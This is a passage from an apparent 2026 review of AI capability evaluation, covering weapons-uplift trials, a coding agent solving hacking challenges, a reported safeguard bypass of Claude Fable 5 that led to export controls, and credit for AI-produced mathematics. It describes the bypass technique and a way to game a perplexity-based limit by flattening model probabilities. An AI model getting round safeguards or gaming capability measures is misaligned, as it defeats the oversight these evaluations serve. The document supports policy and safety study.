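The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. For these tasks, even a perfect measurement of uplift would have understated what a person could achieve by copying the model's answer. A user can limit a system's performance, as a bad scaffold can. METR makes the same point about the laboratory trial, in which 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them. Real users might learn to do better over several months.

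*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It adds that specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than entirely new skills, while experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Trials of novices can't measure either effect.

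Amazon paid for a broader trial of planning, without any laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans in one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved a model. The participants formed three groups:

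- One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model's help on the second.
- Another planned with a search engine and then stopped.
- The last had the model from the start.

This let Gupta and colleagues measure help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. They counted an uplift as material only if both kinds were statistically significant and each was at least 10% of the grading scale's range. They also asked experts whether the model's instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

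| Area | Plans in which the model's instructions were rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show why an evaluator can't infer uplift from the quality of a model's output. The model's instructions were about equally good in both areas, but they made a material difference only to the radiological plans. Amazon then added safeguards, and a repeat test found no material uplift in that area.

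One comparison in the trial is less convincing because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. Requiring both kinds of uplift guards against mistaking extra time for help from the model, but it could lead evaluators to dismiss a model that helps people only with revision. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert opinion about what would happen.

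### The same hacking challenges, a few months later

Cyber trials are easier to make realistic, because people can attack a practice network without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned one from the research organization RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 people three multi-stage challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

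Few of the differences were statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with getting started than with the whole attack. Half the people with AI had at least one request refused, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

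In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code is a scaffold that lets a model run commands by itself. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

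Participants in the trial used 2025 models as chatbots and had to understand each suggestion and carry it out themselves. The later test used newer models in an agent scaffold and left the person with almost nothing to do. Any of these differences could account for much of the jump. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code or giving new volunteers the 2026 models as chatbots would help separate their effects.

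The jump in ability matters more to an evaluator deciding what to worry about than how much of it came from the model, its training data or the software around it. A trial of chatbots was a poor guide to what a novice could do with an agent a few months later. The challenges still have an important limitation, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, because nobody was defending the practice systems, and real defenders may use AI too.

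Trials are generally too slow and expensive to run before every release. METR notes that four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running, and that a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people spent more than a year on it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what results on quicker benchmarks mean. It accepts that this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the weights.

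### What safety frameworks have in common

The large AI companies have published frameworks that tie release decisions to capability thresholds. Gupta and colleagues compared the wording of several, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They think that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the frameworks largely require an uplift study to show the same three things: that the model helps non-experts, that the help would reliably lead to a usable weapon, and that the model gives expert-level instruction that makes a material difference.

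The agreement does not extend to how to test this. Gupta and colleagues say companies differ substantially in how they define and evaluate their thresholds. They had to decide for themselves how much chemistry a "non-expert" may know and how large a "material" effect must be. They also cite a review of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, which found that none of the reports fully met a proposed reporting standard. Two companies could therefore both report "no significant uplift" after testing different people, against different baselines, with different tools.

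A fixed threshold can also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that today's advanced cyber capabilities may later become ordinary defensive practice. Nearly every model will eventually meet a threshold defined by a particular task, such as finding a certain kind of flaw. A threshold defined by uplift over current tools avoids this problem, but someone has to keep measuring what those tools can do.

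European law leaves similar gaps. Riegler and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act has imposed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models or restricting their availability. The Act also requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts at manipulation, but it doesn't define how to measure this.

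### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models over a disputed finding of this kind. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with safeguards against hacking. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed those safeguards. Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, the first time the government had used export controls on an AI model.

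Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique behind the finding as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The company says the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without getting around any safeguards. CNAS reports that the administration said the finding came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

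Riegler and colleagues use the episode to argue that the government restricted a model because of a finding about a system. The demonstration showed what a model did with one prompt on one task. It couldn't show how much of the result was due to Fable 5 without a comparison in which other models got the same code and tools. Anthropic says it made such a comparison, but the company had an interest in the outcome.

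Even with a fair comparison on minor flaws, the government would have needed to try the technique on harder targets, because a technique that gets a model to find simple flaws might also get it to find serious ones that no public model can find. Anthropic said the technique was narrow, and that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

Restricting a model before anyone has measured the danger is also a reasonable precaution if its developers can't say how much capability others will elicit from it, as Riegler and colleagues concede. But the precaution may not help for long. About three weeks after Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another developer's model had similar scores on expert-level hacking tasks.

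The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. Riegler and colleagues write that US government researchers had by then tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### A scale that can start at zero

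Shortly after the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating such findings, which it is developing with partner companies. It has five levels, from 0 for informational to 4 for critical, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four things:

- how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
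- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily attackers could find out about it

If a finding scores zero on the first criterion, the assessment stops and the finding gets a 0 overall. Riegler and colleagues specify that a finding scores zero if a public tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness, and without extra expert help. Requiring an equivalent harness prevents an assessor from comparing a new model in a good harness with an old one in a bad harness.

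Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a technique that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today the same technique would score zero even if the model's output were identical, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The rule is sensible for judging what a technique adds, but a bad way to judge whether attackers are becoming more dangerous. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time with public tools, and each of five new models raises the rate by 4 points over the best public alternative before becoming public itself. No single release looks alarming, but together they raise the success rate to 30%. Evaluators could detect this cumulative increase by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a certain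 year.

It also matters who scores the evaluations. CNAS proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and National Security Agency receive reports of such techniques, reproduce them, and test them on models from across the industry. CNAS's four criteria overlap with Anthropic's, and one is how dangerous the unlocked material is compared with what is already available. A government body with access to many companies' models could run the comparison that was missing in June, and it would have less stake in the result than the developer.

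### Who should test the assembled system

A security company, a university group or a hobbyist may build a scaffold, and the model's developer may never hear of them. If a dangerous ability appears only when someone combines the model with the scaffold, it isn't obvious who should have tested for it.

The developer is the natural first choice to run these evaluations because it knows the model best and can test it before release, often with help from government institutes and other outside testers. But even together they can't try every scaffold that others will build. Riegler and colleagues think the developer should publish its results as a lower bound on the model's abilities and state the conditions under which it got them. Developers that run their models on their own servers can also see how people use them, so they should do more monitoring. Those that publish the weights can't monitor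 use this way, so they should test more thoroughly before release.

Riegler and colleagues would make whoever assembles a system responsible for assessing the whole of it, because that person controls what the parts do together and is best placed to foresee it. They find the same principle in several European laws. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds someone else's component into a product is responsible for the security of the result, even if the component was free.

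But these laws fit scaffold builders poorly. Many duties begin only when someone puts a product on the market or into service, and a research group may use its scaffold only internally. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as a provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Building a scaffold involves no training, so even one that quadrupled a model's success rate would fall below that threshold.

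Riegler and colleagues accept the objection that criminals won't assess their own tools, and they limit the duty to people who report capability figures or rely on them, such as evaluators, companies that build products on models, and public buyers. This makes the duty a rule about honest measurement, and dealing with criminals would still require restrictions on access.

Assemblers also can't do the evaluations alone. A small company that builds a harness may have no biologist or security expert, and it can't see the model's training data or switch off the model's refusals. Independent testers could fill part of the gap if developers gave them enough access and someone paid for the work. It would probably be most workable to divide the evaluations according to what each party knows, with the developer reporting what it elicited and how, the assembler testing what its own additions change,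 and an outside body checking the combinations that could do the most harm.

### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

All this testing is slow and expensive, which makes a single number attractive. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

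Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It takes little compute to calculate, changes smoothly as models improve, and can be measured without building a scaffold or recruiting volunteers. It also doesn't require evaluators to guess in advance which abilities will turn out to be dangerous.

Comparing companies' perplexity scores would take care, because perplexity is an average per token and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens and has a perplexity of 8 on it. That is log₂ 8, or 3, bits per token, and 75 bits for the passage. Another model splits the same passage into 20 tokens and has a perplexity of 12, which is about 3.6 bits per token and 72 bits for the passage. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting bits per character on an agreed text.

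Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The experiments with scaffolds support the first of these objections. Perplexity depends only on the model's weights and the text being scored, so it stays the same when someone gives the model better tools, a longer memory or a hundred times as many tokens. An agent took less than an hour to solve hacking challenges that people using chatbots had failed to solve, and a limit on perplexity would not have accounted for what the agent's scaffold contributed. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish between a model that has learned about hacking and one that has learned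 about poetry.

A company trying to stay within a limit might game the measurement by making its model look like a worse predictor. It could flatten the model's probabilities slightly beforehand, for instance by changing those of two possible next tokens from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. If the tokens actually occur 90% and 10% of the time, perplexity rises from about 1.38 to 1.49. The most likely token is still the most likely, so software that always picks it would produce exactly the same output. Auditors could forbid this, but they would need access to the model to detect it.

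A limit on perplexity would restrict base training but not reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and the model's dangerous abilities could grow too, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills did during post-training.

Perplexity might still be useful as an early signal. If a new base model predicts text much better than the last one, its developer has a reason to repeat the expensive tests before building anything on it. A model would also need those tests again whenever its post-training, its tools or the people who can use it change, even if its perplexity doesn't.

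## Who deserves credit for results produced with AI

Deserving credit for a result is different from being able to produce it. A mathematician who proved a theorem in 1965 and has since died still deserves credit for it, although she can no longer prove it. A student who could have proved the theorem but never tried deserves no credit for it.

### A stranger's directions

The philosopher John Greco argues that a person knows something if she believes the truth because of her own intellectual ability. In his view, she then deserves credit for being right, as an archer deserves credit for a skillful hit but not for a lucky one.

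In *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007), Jennifer Lackey argues, against Greco, that we can know things without deserving credit for them. In her example, Morris gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city extremely well and gives him perfect directions. Morris now knows where the tower is, but he is right mainly because of what the stranger knows. If Greco says that Morris's small contribution is enough for credit, Lackey argues, his theory will also count some beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge, which it was supposed to rule out.

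Greco replied that people can share credit. Suppose a soccer player receives a brilliant pass in front of an open goal and taps the ball in. The pass took more skill, but the scorer still deserves credit for the goal. He would deserve none if he hadn't been paying attention and the ball had bounced in off his head. Similarly, Morris deserves some credit if he can tell whom to believe, for example, if he would have ignored directions from someone obviously joking.

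This seems a good defense of Morris's credit for knowing where the tower is, but he deserves no credit for working out the route. The same applies to someone who asks a model whether a conjecture is true and verifies the model's proof with the proof checker Lean. She can know the answer, and deserve some credit for knowing it, without having discovered the proof. If she had no way to tell a good proof from a bad one, she would be more like the player who wasn't paying attention.

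### Ten problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which ones are still open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that in October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers made similar claims.

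Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and the website listed them as open only because he hadn't known about those papers. Weil deleted his post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". That seems unfair to the model, which by Bloom's account had found references. It was Weil's post that presented the solutions as new. GPT-5 did something useful in finding ten papers that a specialist had missed, but the credit for the solutions belongs to the people who wrote those papers.

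A proof checker can't prevent an old result from being credited as new, because a copied proof passes as easily as an original one. Somebody has to search the literature, and even a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the result is new. In a made-up example, suppose 30% of AI solutions to supposedly open problems are already in print, and an expert search finds the earlier solution 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the solution is old falls from 30% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.7), or about 8%.

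The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which more than 4,400 people have signed, asks anyone who publishes mathematics with AI to make an active effort to find the sources behind a result, and to say so in the paper if they can't attribute it satisfactorily. In October 2026, Terence Tao announced a public repository where specialists can correct OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, including their incomplete citations (Torres, 2026, *No. 031*).

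### Old ideas in new proofs

The Erdős solutions were entirely old, but many AI results are partly new. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten proofs by an internal version of its model Astra, and said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts then read the nearly 250-page manuscript. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes what they found in two of the proofs.

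One proof improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. It depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, which the manuscript presented as original. The other proof shows that not every group, a kind of algebraic structure, can be approximated by simpler ones in a certain way. Its key step combines ideas from two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

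Both theorems were new, unlike the results in the Erdős episode, but the earlier authors still deserved credit for their ideas. Miller accused OpenAI of misconduct. The group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the second proof, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI changed its announcement and said it would make small updates to the paper.

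Credit is harder to assign when the earlier work is unpublished. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year, also with AI, and Buckmaster says they had key results by 15 August. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any connection between its proof and other research.

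Even if the agents used nobody else's ideas, the rumor helped OpenAI decide where to spend its computing power. In his essay *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician András Juhász argues that racing a rival to a result may be unpleasant but should be kept separate from using the rival's idea without credit. He adds that people sometimes forget a conversation and later "rediscover" an idea from it, and he compares this to a model trained on the conversation. He doesn't claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes.

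### Whose name goes on the paper

Researchers, companies and publishers have no common rule for crediting an AI system, as four examples from 2026 show.

| Result | Named as author |
|---|---|
| A physics paper, February | Four physicists, and Kevin Weil "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2 |
| OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, May | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's alternative disproof, May | Claude |
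| A fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, November | Three computer scientists |

The first example comes from *What does generative AI mean for science?* by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) describes the second and third as the companies' usual practice, with OpenAI signing as a company and Anthropic listing its model.

The Leiden Declaration says that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. Most publishers also refuse to list AI tools as authors, following the Committee on Publication Ethics, which reasons that a tool can't take responsibility for the work. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) gives a moral version of this argument and says that scientists who use such agents must oversee them, disclose what they did, and answer questions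 about the research.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* takes the opposite view, saying that putting human names on a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how the proof came about. The company takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributes the arguments to its model. One of the Declaration's authors, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, called it "very clever and extremely political" to take "all responsibility and no credit".

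A person can coherently take responsibility for work that someone else did, as an editor does when publishing an anonymous report. But OpenAI has an interest in who gets credit, because a proof attributed to its model also advertises the model. Silicon Reckoner, a blog that defends the Declaration, says that its position on authorship is also political and doesn't follow from the concept of an author.

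People disagree largely because readers take an author's name to show both who had the ideas and who will answer for them. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) defines the author as the person who can answer for a text. By that definition, a human can be the author of a proof that a model found. But readers will usually assume that she also had the ideas, so she needs to tell them if she didn't.

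The Computational Complexity blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) tests these intuitions with a professor and a student who write a paper together by email. The professor discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The post says the student's name should come off the paper, but that it would feel strange for the professor to publish as the only author. Dahlgren's *The Leiden Declaration* raises a similar question about a real case, Erdős problem 1196. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem, Liam Price wrote the prompt, and experts verified the result.

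The same blog post accepts "OpenAI" as the author of the unit distance paper because many employees contributed to the unreleased model, much as thousands of physicists share credit for a discovery at a particle collider. However, the post treats a released model as a tool, and an outsider who solves a problem with it doesn't owe the company authorship. On this view, two proofs by the same model can have different authors even though the same ability produced both.

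Any rule publishers choose depends on researchers saying what they used. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami) found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Quanta reported that about half disclosed some AI contribution by late November. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to mention it. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. In his own, he says that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to look up facts, legal precedents and forgotten words, and that he wrote all the text himself.

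### A faster way to connect a network

The paper on minimum spanning trees is a good test of these rules because its authors were very frank. Suppose a company wants to link a set of towns by cable and knows the price of each of m possible links. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every town. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that finds this tree in a number of steps proportional to m and makes no random choices.

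Lecture notes from the University of Illinois list the earlier results that came close. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached that speed with a method that makes random choices. In 2000 Chazelle avoided random choices but needed slightly more steps, by a factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published a method and proved it was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, although they did not know how fast that was.

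Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved the problem in November 2026. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra). They verified, simplified and clarified its work.

If the new method works only by comparing prices, as Pettie and Ramachandran's does, then their method must also take a number of steps proportional to m, because no method of this kind can be faster than theirs by more than a constant factor. They would then deserve credit for a fast enough method, published 24 years before anyone could prove its speed, but not for the proof.

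The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher in the field, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the paper. Khanna and his colleagues probably qualify, since checking and simplifying a difficult proof is intellectual work. If they had published Astra's output unchanged, perhaps nobody would have qualified, because the model isn't human, the people would have contributed too little, and the ACM doesn't currently accept a group or company as an author.

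A commenter on Silicon Reckoner suggests letting an AI be a co-author while the human authors take responsibility for everything. A less disruptive solution would be to state separately who had the ideas, who checked them and who answers for the paper. The three computer scientists did most of this when they described their work.

### What the writers of the corpus are owed

None of these author lists includes the people who wrote the training data. One argument for crediting them is that the models depend on their work. The model trained only on text from before 1931 could barely program, and a model trained without mathematics papers would presumably be bad at mathematics. The Leiden Declaration says that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". It also says that models often fail to cite the works they draw on. This can harm researchers, because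 citations help them get jobs and grants.

The objection is that human authors don't credit everyone they learned from either. Morris might thank the stranger in Chicago, but not the surveyors who mapped the city. Computational Complexity wouldn't list the mathematicians in the training data as authors even if it could, because researchers cite the work they rely on rather than making its writers co-authors. Stunlaw's *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) suggests that scholars have always assembled their work from other people's, and that language models only make this more visible.

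The objection is convincing against making the whole corpus a co-author, but it doesn't excuse a missing citation. Mathematicians don't cite whoever taught them algebra, but they are expected to cite a paper whose argument they use, which is what Miller wanted. Whether Astra copied him matters to the charge of plagiarism, but he would deserve a citation even if the model had never trained on his paper and had worked out the argument itself, because he published it first. OpenAI could therefore have given him proper credit by searching the literature, without tracing anything through the weights.

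Dividing credit among all the writers would be much less useful. OpenAI says the ten solutions would cost $2,000 in computing fees. Suppose a company divided that sum among the texts in a corpus as large as Olmo 3's, in proportion to their length. A paper of 20,000 tokens makes up about one part in 275 million of that corpus, so its authors would get less than a thousandth of a cent. Miller's paper would get the same share as an equally long collection of recipes. Basing the shares on influence estimates wouldn't make them much fairer, because Lee and colleagues' rankings changed from one training run to the next.

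Writers may also have a claim to be asked or paid when companies train on their work, whether or not they deserve credit for a particular proof. Sloman, a mathematics writer, quotes a critic who finds it "deeply concerning" that companies use the work of mathematicians who never intended to contribute to AI. The Leiden Declaration calls for an end to training on such material without consent, and for publishing contracts that let authors opt out. Better citations wouldn't meet that demand, because an AI-generated paper can correctly cite an author who never agreed to let a company train on her work.
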